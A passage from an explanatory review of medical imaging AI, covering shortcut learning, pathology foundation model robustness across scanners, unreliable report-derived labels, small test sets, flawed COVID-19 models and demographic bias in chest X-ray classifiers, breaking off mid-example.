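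Researchers often train a network to predict the hospital, as Zech and colleagues did. Success shows that the image contains information about the hospital, but not that a disease model uses it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the same distinction for information inside a model. It recommends varying the suspect feature while keeping the clinical content the same, which is what the ink experiment did.

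*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) measured directly whether a model's disease score followed a shortcut, such as the patient's age. The researchers first showed that networks could recognise many attributes in the X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, including sex (AUC 0.96), obesity (0.91) and a pacemaker (0.97). They then chose training patients so that an attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly. In one version, every patient with heart failure was 63 or older and every patient without it was younger. In the test set of 111 patients, age and heart failure were unrelated.

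The resulting model detected heart failure with an AUC of 0.66. The same scores were better at predicting whether a patient was 63 or older, with an AUC of 0.81.

Age can be a useful clue, since many diseases are more common in older people. Jabbour and colleagues object only to correlations that may not hold in other populations. But even a correlation that holds everywhere can be a problem for a doctor, who already knows the patient's age and may count it twice if the model has used it too.

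### How to remove one

The simplest remedy is balanced sampling, which means choosing training patients so that the disease is equally common at every hospital. When Zech and colleagues did this, their model performed about equally well inside and outside the training hospitals. But balancing can waste a lot of data. To raise hospital B's rate to 30% in the earlier example, a developer would have to keep its 20 ill patients and discard all but 47 of its 980 healthy ones. The developer also has to know about the shortcut, and few would have thought to balance for images with black and white reversed.

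Jabbour and colleagues tried pretraining instead. They trained a network on two large public collections of chest X-rays, and then on pneumonia in their own patients, where the label had no link to the attribute in question. Next they froze everything except the last layer and trained that layer on the skewed heart failure data. The last layer can only reweight features that the network has already learned, so it has less opportunity to pick up a new shortcut. Each step helped in the experiment on age:

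| Training method | AUC for heart failure | AUC of the same scores for age |
|---|---|---|
| All layers trained on the skewed data | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Public X-rays first, then all layers | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Public X-rays first, then the last layer only | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Public X-rays, then pneumonia, then the last layer only | 0.84 | 0.73 |

A model that ignored age would score about 0.5 in the last column, so the method weakened the shortcut but did not remove it. The shortcut based on sex was more persistent. The same method raised the AUC for heart failure from 0.59 to 0.73, but the model's scores still predicted sex better than heart failure, with an AUC of 0.84.

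In another experiment, the researchers blurred the images of patients with and without heart failure by slightly different amounts. This shortcut lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.53, and pretraining raised it to only 0.69. The method also needs a related disease with cleaner data, because most of the benefit disappeared when the pneumonia labels were strongly linked to the blurring too.

Adversarial training is meant to remove all information about the hospital from a model's features. Developers train a second network to identify the hospital from the diagnostic network's features, and they penalise the diagnostic network whenever the second one succeeds. Ideally, the remaining features are useful for diagnosis without revealing the hospital.

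Real disease can also indicate the hospital. In the two-hospital example, 300 of the 320 ill patients came from A, so a network that detected pneumonia perfectly would also reveal a lot about where patients came from. Penalising it for that would push it to ignore signs of pneumonia. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* also warns that forcing a model to ignore a factor may remove a shortcut, a legitimate difference between patients, or both. Balancing the hospitals first would reduce the conflict, but the developer would have to discard data again.

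### Whether foundation models still take shortcuts

Developers hoped that training foundation models on large, varied datasets would make them less sensitive to such differences. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that this helps but does not solve the problem.

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one abnormality at a time to normal chest X-rays. They then gave the original and edited versions to four models, including the foundation models ELIXR-B and Ark+. Adding one abnormality also raised the scores for the others, as if the models had learned that abnormalities tend to occur together. Some of the increase was justified, because the generator often enlarged the heart without being instructed to. When the researchers added edited images to the training data of their own model, its AUC improved for five of six findings on outside data. But the model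 then tended to miss a second abnormality when one was already present, because each edited image had been given only one.

The evidence of shortcuts is weaker for MedCLIP, the model trained on chest X-rays and reports. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports patterns that suggest shortcuts for collapsed lung but not for an enlarged heart. One of the scanners compared in the study had only four positive cases in the test set, and the data contained many errors, including a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

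Researchers have studied this problem more in pathology, where laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten foundation models on 2,000 small patches of tissue from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, it found the 50 others that the model represented most similarly, then compared how many shared the patch's cancer type with how many shared its centre. Only Virchow2 had more matches on cancer type than on centre, by a ratio of just 1.2 to 1.

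Similarities between image patches from the same centre led to errors. When a simple classifier built on the model Phikon-v2 chose the wrong cancer type, the most similar patches of that wrong type came from the same centre as the test patch more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

A larger benchmark, PathoROB, covers 20 models and 34 centres. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that helped develop it, reported in June 2026 that the models' features identified the hospital with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it had associated with healthy tissue. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), summarising PathoROB's results, gives robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877, with no model fully robust, and notes that models with more training data tended to do better. *Atlas 2* (2026) reports that its newer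 models are the most robust in its own comparison. Aignostics, one of the companies behind Atlas 2, also helped create PathoROB, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, tested whether these differences change predictions for the same patient. They built models to predict survival in colorectal cancer from the features of eight foundation models. For each of 2,875 patients, they used one slide prepared and scanned in the UK and another, from the same tumour, prepared in Norway and scanned on five machines. Switching to a different slide or scanner changed the predicted outcome for 9% to 25% of patients on average, depending on the foundation model. Some of these changes may reflect real differences between the two slices of tumour, but changes between scans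 of the Norwegian slide cannot, because the tissue is the same.

The researchers then added two penalties during training, one for different scores on scans of the same tissue and one for differences in the scans' features. For six of the eight foundation models, predictions now agreed across scans for more than 93% of patients. Accuracy often improved too. In a second task, predicting whether early cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the AUC with Virchow2 rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Too strong a penalty reduced accuracy, and the best strength varied with the model and the task.

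Other researchers have adjusted the foundation models themselves. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the average PathoROB score of ten models rose from 0.72 to 0.87, with no loss of performance on other tasks. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), every model improved and scores tended towards 0.9. These gains are substantial, but a high average score doesn't guarantee stable results on a scanner that the benchmark didn't include. A laboratory that buys a new scanner can check this by rescanning old slides and comparing the model's results on the old and new scans.

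## Too few images and unreliable labels

Testing a model at several hospitals takes a lot of images, and most researchers have few. Many rely on a handful of public collections, where the labels often come from software that extracted them from written reports. The same collections usually supply the test cases, so a good score may be a poor guide to how a model would do in a clinic.

### Why images are scarce

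Hospitals produce huge numbers of scans but release few of them. *Project Imaging-X* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 1,000 open collections of medical images. Most public collections hold only thousands of images, while the largest collections of everyday photographs hold billions.

Privacy is one reason few medical images are shared. Deleting the patient's name isn't enough, because a brain scan can show the face and an X-ray may have text printed on it. Companies also have a commercial reason not to share, because data that their competitors lack gives them an advantage (Oakden-Rayner, 2019, *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*).

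Labeling images also takes a lot of time. A radiologist who spent one minute on each of the 112,120 X-rays in the public collection ChestX-ray14 would need almost 1,900 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Some diseases are so rare that even a large collection has few examples. Fewer than 0.5% of the images in ChestX-ray14 have the label for hiatus hernia, where part of the stomach pushes up into the chest.

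Three other chest X-ray collections are also in wide use. *CheXpert* (2019) describes one from Stanford, *PadChest* (2019) one from Alicante in Spain, and *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) one from Boston. CT collections are smaller, and CT-RATE is among the largest:

| Collection | Images | Patients or examinations |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 X-rays | 30,805 patients |
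| PadChest | 168,861 X-rays | 109,931 examinations |
| CheXpert | 224,316 X-rays | 65,240 patients |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 X-rays | 227,827 examinations |
| CT-RATE | 25,692 chest CT scans | 21,304 patients |

The four X-ray collections together contain about 880,000 images. Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used about 4 million from the Mayo Clinic alone for *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, but outside researchers cannot download those images.

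Image counts also overstate how varied a collection is. In ChestX-ray14, 151 patients, or 0.5% of the total, account for 10% of the images. Oakden-Rayner suggests that many of the repeat images come from intensive care, where staff may X-ray a patient every day with little change between images.

### What a small test set can show

A model that finds 45 of 50 cancers has a sensitivity of 90%, but a different 50 patients would probably give a different figure. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true sensitivities that fit the result, runs from 79% to 96%. The model would miss about one cancer in five at the lower end and one in 25 at the upper end.

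Finding 450 of 500 cancers would narrow the interval to between 87% and 92%. But only patients with the disease count towards sensitivity, so in a screening programme where 1% of women have cancer, a test with 50 cancers needs 5,000 women and a test with 500 needs 50,000.

Published tests often use few images. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) found a median test set of 500 images in studies that classify images, and 62 in studies that outline organs or lesions. It concluded that tests this small often can't show that a new model beats an old one. If 50 of the 500 images show disease, a new model with 90% sensitivity detects it in 45 of them, and an old one with 86% detects it in 43.

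Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, looked for the same problem in eight contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. Each contest had two test sets, one with scores that entrants could see as they worked and one with scores kept private until the end. In five contests, models' scores varied between the two sets by more than the gap between the winner and an entrant at the edge of the top 10%. In a sixth, scores dropped on the private set by more than the winner's lead. Only the other two contests had winners that clearly improved on their rivals.

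Small studies can also make a whole field look too successful. Varoquaux and Cheplygina combined 478 studies that used machine learning to diagnose Alzheimer's disease or its early stages, and found that larger studies tended to report worse accuracy. More data shouldn't make a model worse, but the larger studies were closer to real clinical conditions. Small studies are also more likely to get a very good result by luck, which helps them get published.

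### Reused and leaked test data

The test set should stay unused until the end of development, but many teams soon use a public one. Suppose 100 teams each build a model with a true accuracy of 80% and test it on the same 200 images. If their errors are unrelated, the best team will score about 87% by luck. That team publishes its score, but its model is still only 80% accurate on new patients.

A single team can also get a misleadingly high score if it keeps adjusting its model and checking it on the same test set. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a demonstration in which this produced better-than-chance results on random data, where there was nothing to learn. They recommend that developers set aside a test set of at least several hundred cases, and ideally thousands, before doing anything else.

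A more direct failure occurs when images of the same patient are in both the training set and the test set. In ChestX-ray14, 84% of the images belong to patients with more than one image. If a developer put a random 20% of the images in the test set, at least four in five of them would show a patient who also appears in the training set. Splitting the images by patient, as was done for CheXNet, avoids this but requires a reliable patient identifier.

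### Labels taken from reports

Labelling software for chest X-rays searches the radiologist's report for words such as "pneumonia" and checks whether the sentence rules the finding out, so "No sign of pneumonia" becomes a negative label. The software used for CheXpert also has a label for uncertain findings.

Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, checked the ChestX-ray14 labels against the images, using 50 X-rays for each label. Oakden-Rayner applied both a permissive rule, which accepted a label if the finding was at all plausible, and a stricter rule closer to clinical practice. The first column of figures below comes from the team that built ChestX-ray14, who had tested their software on reports from a different collection.

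| Label | Correct according to reports | Correct on the image, permissive rule | Correct on the image, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Fluid around the lung | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Emphysema | not tested | 14% | 10% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% | 62% |

With only 50 images per label, these figures are imprecise too. The 70% for an enlarged heart has a confidence interval of 56% to 81%. The figures also depend on one reader, and radiologists often disagree. But the emphysema result is too low for either problem to explain. Emphysema is a lung disease, but the word also describes air trapped under the skin, which 86% of the images with this label showed.

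Technically, 90% of the labels for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, were correct. But 80% of those images showed a chest drain, the treatment for the condition, and the lung often no longer looked collapsed. Among patients without a drain, who most need a diagnosis, 60% of the labels were correct.

Better software would have caught the emphysema error, but it can't recover findings the radiologist never wrote down. Radiologists write reports to answer a referring doctor's question, and they leave out findings that are already known or irrelevant to it. Sometimes they write only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray.

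Oakden-Rayner checked whether the findings named by labels were present, but not how many findings the labels missed. Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, measured missed findings in the MIMIC-CXR collection. Radiologists reviewed 2,160 examinations and found an enlarged heart in 1,080 of them. The collection's labels recorded 14 of those. For the other 1,066, the report said the heart was not enlarged in 55 cases and did not mention the problem in 1,011.

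That 1% is probably too pessimistic for the collection as a whole. The audit left out patients who had gone to intensive care, and 92% of the examinations it included had the label "No Finding". The labels were also more reliable for other conditions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.01 for an enlarged heart and 0.32 for fluid around the lung, though 0.32 is still low.

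Errors like these can go unnoticed because the test labels contain them too. Suppose 100 patients in a test set have an enlarged heart, but the reports mention only 50. A model that finds all 100 appears to raise 50 false alarms, while one that has learned which enlarged hearts radiologists mention gets a perfect score.

Asking radiologists directly for labels helps, but only if the question is clear. For MURA, a Stanford collection of arm and hand X-rays, radiologists marked each examination as normal or abnormal while writing their reports. Oakden-Rayner found that they had marked 92% of examinations with fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of those with worn joints. Many had apparently taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. The collection doesn't give ages, so nobody outside Stanford could check this.

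### Merged collections and the COVID-19 models

A radiologist may write "pneumonia" partly because the patient has a fever, but the network isn't given that information. Without patients' ages, developers also can't tell whether their healthy and ill patients are comparable. These gaps in clinical detail get worse when someone combines several collections and republishes them under a new name.

COVID-19 research had nearly all of these problems. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a 2021 review by Roberts and colleagues, who searched for studies from January to early October 2020 that used machine learning to diagnose COVID-19 from chest images or predict its course. They found 2,212 studies. Of these, 415 looked relevant, and 320 remained after a full reading. The reviewers then dropped 258, mostly because the papers did not describe their methods well enough for anyone to repeat them. None of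 the remaining 62 described a model fit for clinical use.

Of those 62 studies, 55 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and the other seven gave too little information to rule it out. Forty-eight tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. In 16, the comparison group came from a collection of images of children aged one to five, so a model could do well by telling adults from children. Among the models that predicted how patients would fare, only eight combined images with clinical data such as blood tests.

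Anyone could add images to several of the public COVID-19 collections without proof that the patient had the disease. Some collections were made by merging others, and Roberts and colleagues called these "Frankenstein datasets". The makers of one did not realise that one of the collections they had merged already contained another. In a separate case, researchers reported a successful external validation on a collection that included their own training images.

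The reviewers could judge only what the papers reported, and a badly described model might still work. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* addressed this limitation by testing models on independent data from several hospitals. Many of the original papers had reported AUCs above 0.90, but the new tests did not reproduce those results.

### Training with fewer labels

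The oldest way to cope with too few images is transfer learning. CheXNet, for example, started as a network trained on everyday photographs. Roberts and colleagues thought it was unclear how much this approach helped the COVID-19 models. Medical foundation models learn from medical images instead of everyday photographs, often without labels.

Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, estimated how many labels this saves. They took several networks, froze their weights, and trained only a final layer to recognise each of 21 chest findings, using between 5 and 1,000 positive cases and five normal cases for each positive one. They then fitted a curve to the results:

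AUC(n) = α − β / n^γ

Here n is the number of positive cases, α is the AUC the model would approach with unlimited data, and β and γ describe how far below that it starts and how quickly it catches up. From the results with small training sets, the researchers projected how many positive cases each network would need for an AUC of 0.90:

| Finding | Network trained on everyday photographs | Trained on medical images alone | Trained on X-rays with text |
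|---|---|---|---|
| Lung fibrosis | 2,545 | 104 | 8 |
| Shifted mediastinum (the centre of the chest) | over 1 million | 7,904 | 22 |
| Rib fracture | over 1 million | over 1 million | 92 |
| Enlarged heart | over 1 million | over 1 million | 2,365 |
| Collarbone fracture | over 1 million | over 1 million | over 1 million |

The network in the last column, XraySigLIP, needed fewer than 100 positive cases for 13 of the 20 findings with a projection. That is a large reduction, but some of the projections look too optimistic. For atelectasis, where part of the lung has lost its air, the curve predicted an AUC of 0.90 from 67 cases, yet XraySigLIP reached only 0.81 with all the cases available. The task was also easier than clinical work, because the negative cases were normal, whereas real patients often have some other disease. The labels came from the MIMIC-CXR reports, so they share the reports'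 omissions.

Munk, Cerri and colleagues ran a contest, described in *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026), that gave entrants 21 labelled brain scans from India, 13 of them with an infarct (tissue killed by a blocked blood vessel), and tested their models on 320 scans from Denmark. The best foundation model had an AUC of 0.79. A network with no pretraining reached about 0.58 from the same 21 scans, and about 0.68 from 80 labelled Danish scans. Pretraining therefore raised the AUC more than using about four times as many labelled scans, all from Denmark, did.

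An AUC of 0.79 is still too low for a doctor to rely on, and the results for outlining brain tumours were much worse. The best model scored 0.28 on a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the expert's outline.

Pretraining doesn't always help. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) compared brain-imaging foundation models with a simple CNN trained from scratch, across 41 combinations of task and scan type. The existing models did not consistently beat the CNN, though the paper's new model did, by 3.7% in average AUC. Munk and colleagues warn that their contest tested only very small training sets, so it doesn't show how well pretraining works for tasks with plenty of labels. Pretraining's advantage may shrink as labels accumulate.

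Pretraining more clearly reduced the need for labels in a narrower task, tracing blood vessels on X-ray angiograms. *Vascular anatomy-aware self-supervised pre-training for X-ray angiogram analysis* (2026) reports that a pretrained model given 10% of the labels slightly outperformed models trained from scratch on all of them.

Labels remain useful even with enormous amounts of data. Ilse and colleagues continued training an existing foundation model on up to 3.5 million Mayo Clinic X-rays and their reports. Adding simple labels for tubes and lines, such as feeding tubes, still improved the model significantly, perhaps because reports often leave them out. They also found that for some tasks 30,000 of the clinic's own images were enough to beat the publicly available models. A large hospital could collect that many, but a small one might struggle.

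### Federated learning and synthetic images

Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without handing over their images. A coordinator sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own patients' images and returns the new weights, and the coordinator averages them and starts another round. The average usually counts each hospital in proportion to its number of images, so if a hospital with 3,000 images returns 0.40 for some weight and a hospital with 1,000 returns 0.20, the new value is 0.35.

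This could give researchers access to images that privacy rules keep from being shared, but it doesn't help with the labels, which each hospital still has to produce. It also makes faults in the data harder to find. Zech and colleagues found the X-rays with black and white reversed by looking through the images, which nobody can do across a dozen hospitals if the images never leave them.

Synthetic images are another proposed remedy. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how image generators can enlarge small collections, but warns that the generators may invent features. In the RoentMod experiment, training on edited X-rays helped with most findings but made the model prone to miss a second abnormality. Synthetic images are more limited for rare diseases, because a generator trained on 20 patients can produce 1,000 pictures but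 has no information about how the disease looks in anyone else.

None of these methods reduces the number of real, carefully labelled patients needed for testing. A hospital might now train a useful model for some findings with 50 positive cases, but it would need about 380 more to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within three percentage points.

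## Patients who are missing from the image collections

A model's overall accuracy can look good even if the model performs poorly on a small group of patients. Suppose a test includes 1,000 people with a disease, 950 from a majority group and 50 from a minority. The model detects the disease in 92% of the majority (874 people) and 60% of the minority (30 people). Its overall sensitivity is 904 out of 1,000, or 90.4%. Even if it missed the disease in everyone in the minority, the figure would still be 87.4%.

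If a model performs poorly on a minority group, a doctor who mainly treats that group would be right to distrust it, but a published figure for all patients combined doesn't show the problem. Separate figures for each group would help only a little when the group is small, because they would be imprecise. A sensitivity of 60% measured in 50 patients with the disease has a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 72%.

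### Why a model may fail a group

A network can be less accurate for one group of patients because its training data contain too few of them for it to learn how disease looks in that group. Biased labels can have the same effect. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, their reports describe more of that group's ill patients as healthy, and a network trained on those reports learns to repeat the mistake. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that doctors miss chronic obstructive pulmonary disease more often in Black patients than in white ones.

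Unequal access to care also affects who gets scanned. People who rarely see a doctor contribute few images, and those images may show only advanced disease.

These causes need different remedies. More images can correct under-representation, but if doctors keep missing the disease, more images also bring more wrong labels. Neither more images nor better labels will help someone who never gets a scan. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 review, classified 38% of the instances of bias it found in the literature as data representation problems and 19% as labelling problems. Those figures reflect how often researchers report each problem and don't measure the harm it does.

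### Who is missing

Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, examined 74 studies from 2015 to 2019 that trained diagnostic models on US patients. They could trace the patients to particular states in 56 of the studies. Of those, 22 included patients from California, 15 from Massachusetts and 14 from New York, while 34 states had no patients in any of them. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, about 60% of the traceable studies used patients from those three states alone.

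The state a patient lives in doesn't necessarily change how their X-ray looks, but Kaushal and colleagues argue that it is linked to diet, exposure to chemicals and many other factors that might. The lack of images from some states is therefore a reason to test a model locally, though it doesn't show that the model will fail.

The gaps are wider internationally. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (2026) covers 171 studies. Of the studies that reported where their patients came from, 29% used patients from China and 19% used patients from the United States. Only 4.9% of the patient groups came from lower-middle-income countries, and none came from low-income countries.

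Often nobody can tell who is missing, because the collections don't record details such as skin tone or race. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026) identified 35 public collections of skin images, of which only three record skin tone. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* reports that only 2.1% of individual images had a label for skin type. Most chest X-ray collections lack data on race. Of the four large ones described earlier, only CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR have it. Researchers also don't always report the data they have. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (2025) found that 84% of 390 clinical AI studies, not all of them on imaging, gave no breakdown by ethnicity.

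### What happens when a group is missing

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues isolated the effect of under-representation. They trained networks of CheXNet's design on sets of ChestX-ray14 images in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% came from women. The number of images stayed the same, and men and women had equal numbers of cases of each disease.

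Networks trained on images of only one sex did worse on the other. Even when a sex made up a quarter of the training images, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with an equal split. Networks trained on an equal split did about as well on each sex as networks trained only on that sex.

AI that reads skin photographs also tends to do worse on darker skin. Fahad and colleagues cite work by Benčević and colleagues on a network that outlines skin lesions. It scored 0.904 out of 1 for overlap on light skin, 0.878 on medium skin and 0.744 on dark skin. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) describes a test of diagnostic AI by Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), which used a varied set of photographs with diagnoses confirmed by pathology. The AI did worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*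 (2025), which combined 18 studies, also found that accuracy tended to be higher on lighter skin.

Software probably does worse on dark skin partly because of which patients appear in its training images, though dark skin might also be harder for it to read. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* mentions a model that was trained mainly on East Asian patients and did poorly on white Americans.

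### Ill patients cleared as healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained networks on three chest X-ray collections, separately and together, and looked for ill patients wrongly labeled "no finding", which means that the X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. This error is particularly dangerous because a hospital that uses the label to decide whom to see first may leave an ill patient waiting.

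In MIMIC-CXR, the model wrongly cleared ill patients more often if they were female, Black, Hispanic, under 20 or insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. This error was often even more common among patients who belonged to two of these groups. The pattern for age and sex was similar in CheXpert but not in ChestX-ray14, where the error was most common among men and people over 80. The result for the over-80s is uncertain because the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from that age group.

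The groups whose disease was missed more often also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign of bias towards calling these patients healthy, because a model that was just less accurate for them would make more errors of both kinds.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that ordinary differences between the groups could produce the same pattern. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 have the "no finding" label, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of younger women. A model that has learned this will tend to give younger women higher "no finding" scores, whether they are ill or not. If the same threshold applies to everyone, the model will miss more of the younger women who are ill and raise fewer false alarms among those who are healthy.

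When the labels used to test a model contain the same errors as the labels used to train it, the test is weak evidence of whether the model is biased or fair. A model that repeated doctors' mistakes about Black patients would appear equally accurate for them and for other patients, while a model that found the disease those doctors had missed would appear to be wrong.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested the first objection. They resampled the test patients so that racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and disease rates, then compared the results with those from the original test sets:

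| | White and Black patients, original test set | White and Black patients, matched test set |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly given "no finding", CheXpert | 20% and 23% | 20% and 20% |
| Wrongly given "no finding", MIMIC-CXR | 19% and 25% | 20% and 21% |
| Fluid around the lung detected, CheXpert | 77% and 71% | 78% and 72% |
| Fluid around the lung detected, MIMIC-CXR | 84% and 79% | 85% and 80% |

Matching removed nearly all of the first gap but had almost no effect on the second. Bernhardt and colleagues were therefore right about the "no finding" label, at least for these two groups, but their explanation doesn't account for every gap. Matching also can't correct biased labels, so their second objection still applies.

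In the original MIMIC-CXR test, the model wrongly cleared a quarter of the Black patients who had a disease. They would have faced the same delay whatever the cause, but whoever has to fix the model needs to know it, because a new threshold may correct for different disease rates but not for wrong labels.

### Race in an X-ray

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from a scan, which radiologists generally assume they can't do themselves. When tested on patients from sources not used in training, the networks had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms.

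The researchers then looked for an explanation of how the models identified race. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and predicting it from diagnoses alone gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Bone density differs on average between racial groups, but removing that information from the X-rays left the AUC for identifying Black patients at about 0.95. In most cases, one ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image, so cropping would not hide it.

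Other studies have found a weaker effect. Jabbour and colleagues, whose work on shortcuts appears above, predicted race with an AUC of only 0.66, though from a much smaller collection. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* studied heart ultrasounds at two health systems and attributed predictions of demographics largely to confounders, meaning other differences between the groups.

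Gichoya and colleagues worry that a model might use race as a shortcut to a diagnosis, and that radiologists would not notice because they can't see race in the image. They don't consider the ability to predict race a problem in itself. Glocker and colleagues point out that a disease model may contain information about race without using it. Its last layer may give that information no weight, even if a new last layer could use it to predict race.

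### Corrections that fail at the next hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR and measured how well each model's features could predict a patient's age, race and sex. Models whose features predicted these better tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. This suggests that the models use demographic shortcuts but doesn't prove it, because something else about the training could affect both measures.

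Some of the models had corrections built into their training. One method gave more weight to small groups, and another used adversarial training, with the patient's group in place of the hospital. On new patients from MIMIC-CXR, the rate at which uncorrected models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The best corrected models closed this gap with little change in AUC.

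The researchers then tested the models on five other collections. Models with a high AUC on MIMIC-CXR usually had a high AUC elsewhere, but small gaps between groups often did not stay small. The researchers compared models across 16 combinations of finding and patient characteristic. In five, models with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more, the gaps on MIMIC-CXR were only weakly related to those elsewhere.

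One model trained on CheXpert wrongly cleared ill men and women at almost the same rate. When it was tested on MIMIC-CXR, this rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women. A hospital that relied on the developer's test would not have known that the model could miss more illness in women.

If a developer has data from only one hospital, Yang and colleagues' results suggest choosing the model that encodes the least demographic information over the one with the smallest gap in error rates. On average, models chosen this way had smaller gaps in the other collections, and adversarial training did best of the methods they compared. But as with hospital shortcuts, removing demographic information, especially about age, can also remove real signs of disease. Models with smaller gaps in error rates also tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups, so a score of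 70% might mean a higher risk for one patient than for another.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models can learn from X-rays and written reports without separate disease labels, so they might avoid some labelling bias. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, using CheXzero, a model trained on MIMIC-CXR. On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero matched or outperformed three radiologists for several findings, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for the three findings reported in most detail. But it had larger gaps between demographic groups than the radiologists did.

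The comparison for race is uncertain. About 5% of CheXpert images come from Black patients, so a test set with the same mix would have about 36 such images. The evidence for age and sex is stronger, because the researchers also tested CheXzero on 39,053 images from PadChest that physicians had labelled by hand. Of 48 findings, 31 had a gap of more than five percentage points between men and women, and 45 had one of more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some of these findings were rare, so individual gaps may be inaccurate.

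CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional CNN on new patients from MIMIC-CXR, but generally larger ones on the other collections. A second vision-language model gave similar results. Learning from reports didn't solve the problem for these two models, though newer ones may do better. The reports come from the same doctors as the labels, so both omit any disease the doctors missed.

The researchers also tried adding the patient's sex, race or age to the text prompt. This reduced the gaps for "no finding" and for lung opacity (an unusually white area in the lung), but not for pneumonia.

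### Balancing the data or the thresholds

Rebalancing is the simplest remedy, but it depends on having enough patients. In Larrazabal and colleagues' experiment, the extra images of women came from different women. If a group makes up 5% of a collection and a developer can't get more images of that group, each existing image must count 19 times as much as one from the majority to give the two groups equal weight. The network may then memorise those few patients instead of learning how disease looks in the group.

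Another option is to set a separate threshold for each group, which can work well when a model ranks patients equally well in both groups but gives one group lower scores. Glocker and colleagues' results for fluid around the lung in CheXpert nearly fit this pattern. The AUC was 0.86 for both Black and white patients, but at a single threshold the model detected fluid less often in Black patients and raised fewer false alarms (16%, against 21% in white patients). A lower threshold for Black patients would probably bring both rates close to those for white patients.

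Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues see several problems with setting a separate threshold for each group of patients. The software would need to know each patient's race, which people don't always report consistently. The number of thresholds also grows quickly as categories are combined. Their own categories for MIMIC-CXR (two for sex, five for age, six for race and three for insurance) would produce 180 combinations. The test set had 36,421 images, an average of about 200 per combination, and many combinations would have far fewer. If the model ranks one group's patients less accurately, making both error rates equal across groups could require deliberately worsening the results for the other group.

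Someone also has to decide what should be equal. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 younger patients, of whom 20% are ill, and 1,000 older ones, of whom 60% are ill:

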